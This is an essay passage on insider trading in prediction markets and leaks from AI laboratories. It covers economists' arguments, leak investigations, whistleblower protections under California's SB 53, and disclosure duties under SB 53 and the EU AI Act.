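The economist Robin Hanson, who invented a widely used trading mechanism for prediction markets, has long argued that insiders should be allowed to trade. If the market's purpose is an accurate forecast, the people who know the answer are the most useful participants. Macey and Enriques make a narrower version of this argument. They see the price, which anyone can read for free, as the only useful thing a prediction market produces. They argue that a ban on trading with non-public information would make the price less accurate and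 would also apply to people who had done their own research.

Ordinary traders pay for the more accurate price that insider trading produces. Suppose a contract is worth 40 cents on public information, one trader in ten already knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. A market maker who can't tell the two groups apart has to charge buyers about 45 cents and pay sellers about 35 cents to break even. Traders who don't know the outcome lose about 5 cents a share on average. If many of them leave, the market becomes thinner and may forecast less well.

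Mansour replied on X in February 2026 that insider trading in shares could also make prices more accurate, but the law bans it because people stop trading in markets they consider unfair (quoted in DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Steps Up Market Integrity Amid Prediction Market Insider Trading Scrutiny*). Kalshi earns money from trading, so it has a financial interest in keeping traders.

Macey and Enriques answer that shares and bets deserve different treatment. US shares are worth about $60 trillion and help finance companies and pensions, while all outstanding contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi's US platforms come to less than $500 million. Bettors also choose to play a game in which one person's gain is another's loss. Macey and Enriques further argue that some traders on the other side do better because the insider's buying raises the price. Someone who was going to sell Yes shares anyway might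 get 55 cents instead of 40, and would lose 45 cents instead of 60 if the event happened. But the higher price may also tempt other people to sell, and they would lose money they would otherwise have kept.

The accuracy argument also depends on how much insiders contribute. Macey and Enriques cite research by Gómez-Cram and co-authors as showing that skilled outsiders account for much of these markets' accuracy. If so, markets could forecast fairly well without insiders. But if insiders are rare, the losses they cause are rare too.

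The two sides come closest to agreeing on the kind of contract that concerns AI laboratories. Macey and Enriques accept that trading on a company's secrets can take away the reward for producing them, and they want Rule 180.1 to apply where an employee breaks a confidence. They would also keep exchanges from listing contracts on narrow outcomes that traders can influence. The release of a model on a particular day seems to be such an outcome, because an engineer who has bet against it could find a reason to delay the launch.

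The remaining objection is that a bet can reveal a secret to rivals or foreign states. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that high-volume traders and bots copied likely insiders' positions in Polymarket's military markets, which could make the insiders' bets easier to notice. The pattern was clearest around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026.

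The evidence that the leading accounts belonged to insiders is weaker than it looks. The group reports that they earned an average return of 132%, but it had selected accounts that won at least 75% of their long shots, meaning bets priced at 35 cents or less. Equal bets at 35 cents that win 75% of the time return 0.75 / 0.35 − 1, or 114%, so most of the high return follows from the selection.

Supporters of insider betting value it because it reveals hidden facts. Learning a launch date early has little benefit, since the company will announce it anyway, though a rival could use a few weeks' notice. The public would gain more from early warning of a dangerous model or a concealed accident. But a contract can pay out only on something that eventually becomes public, so prediction markets are poorly suited to revealing the secrets that laboratories most want to keep permanently.

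### The cost of hunting for leakers

An internal investigation can accuse innocent people for the same reason that public alarms are usually false. Suppose 1,000 employees knew a launch date and one of them leaked it. A search of logs and messages that wrongly flags 1% of the innocent staff will produce about ten innocent suspects and perhaps the leaker. Each suspect then has at most about a 9% chance of being guilty. Interviews and bank records can narrow the group, but by then colleagues may know who is under suspicion.

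Employees accused of leaking can defend themselves only if they know the evidence against them, and the three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI said they never received it. A company may have good reason to keep the details secret, since publishing them could reveal the leaked information again. But if it does, other staff may decide that talking to any outsider is too risky.

Leak investigations also threaten whistleblowers, who use the same channels as other leakers. Access logs and marked copies identify whoever passed on a document, whatever their motive. A journalist who prints a marked memo in full could expose the source without realising it.

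California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects some staff who disclose information. If employees work on the risk of serious safety incidents, developers may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

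The list of protected recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, which was central to one of the OpenAI dismissals. Staff in other jobs must rely on more general laws, such as California's protection for employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government.

### What developers have to disclose

Mandatory disclosure could make some leaks unnecessary, but SB 53 makes little information about unreleased models public. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a report on its intended uses and their assessment of catastrophic risks. Sharing a model with an outside company only for evaluation does not trigger the report.

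The law requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments for models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days, and from 2027 the office must publish anonymised, combined information about them each year. Companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish.

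The public would therefore not have learned from these reports that OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, or how an unreleased model had proved a theorem. The public knows about Anthropic's "Model 2" because Anthropic published a risk report on it. SB 53 gives such voluntary promises some force because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and they can be fined if they do not.

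Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations in training, so officials may learn of the model well before launch. The Commission publishes a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risks, but it must respect trade secrets.

Each of these reports lets more officials learn a secret they could bet on. New York is among the states that forbid state officials to use non-public information to profit on prediction markets, according to The Block.
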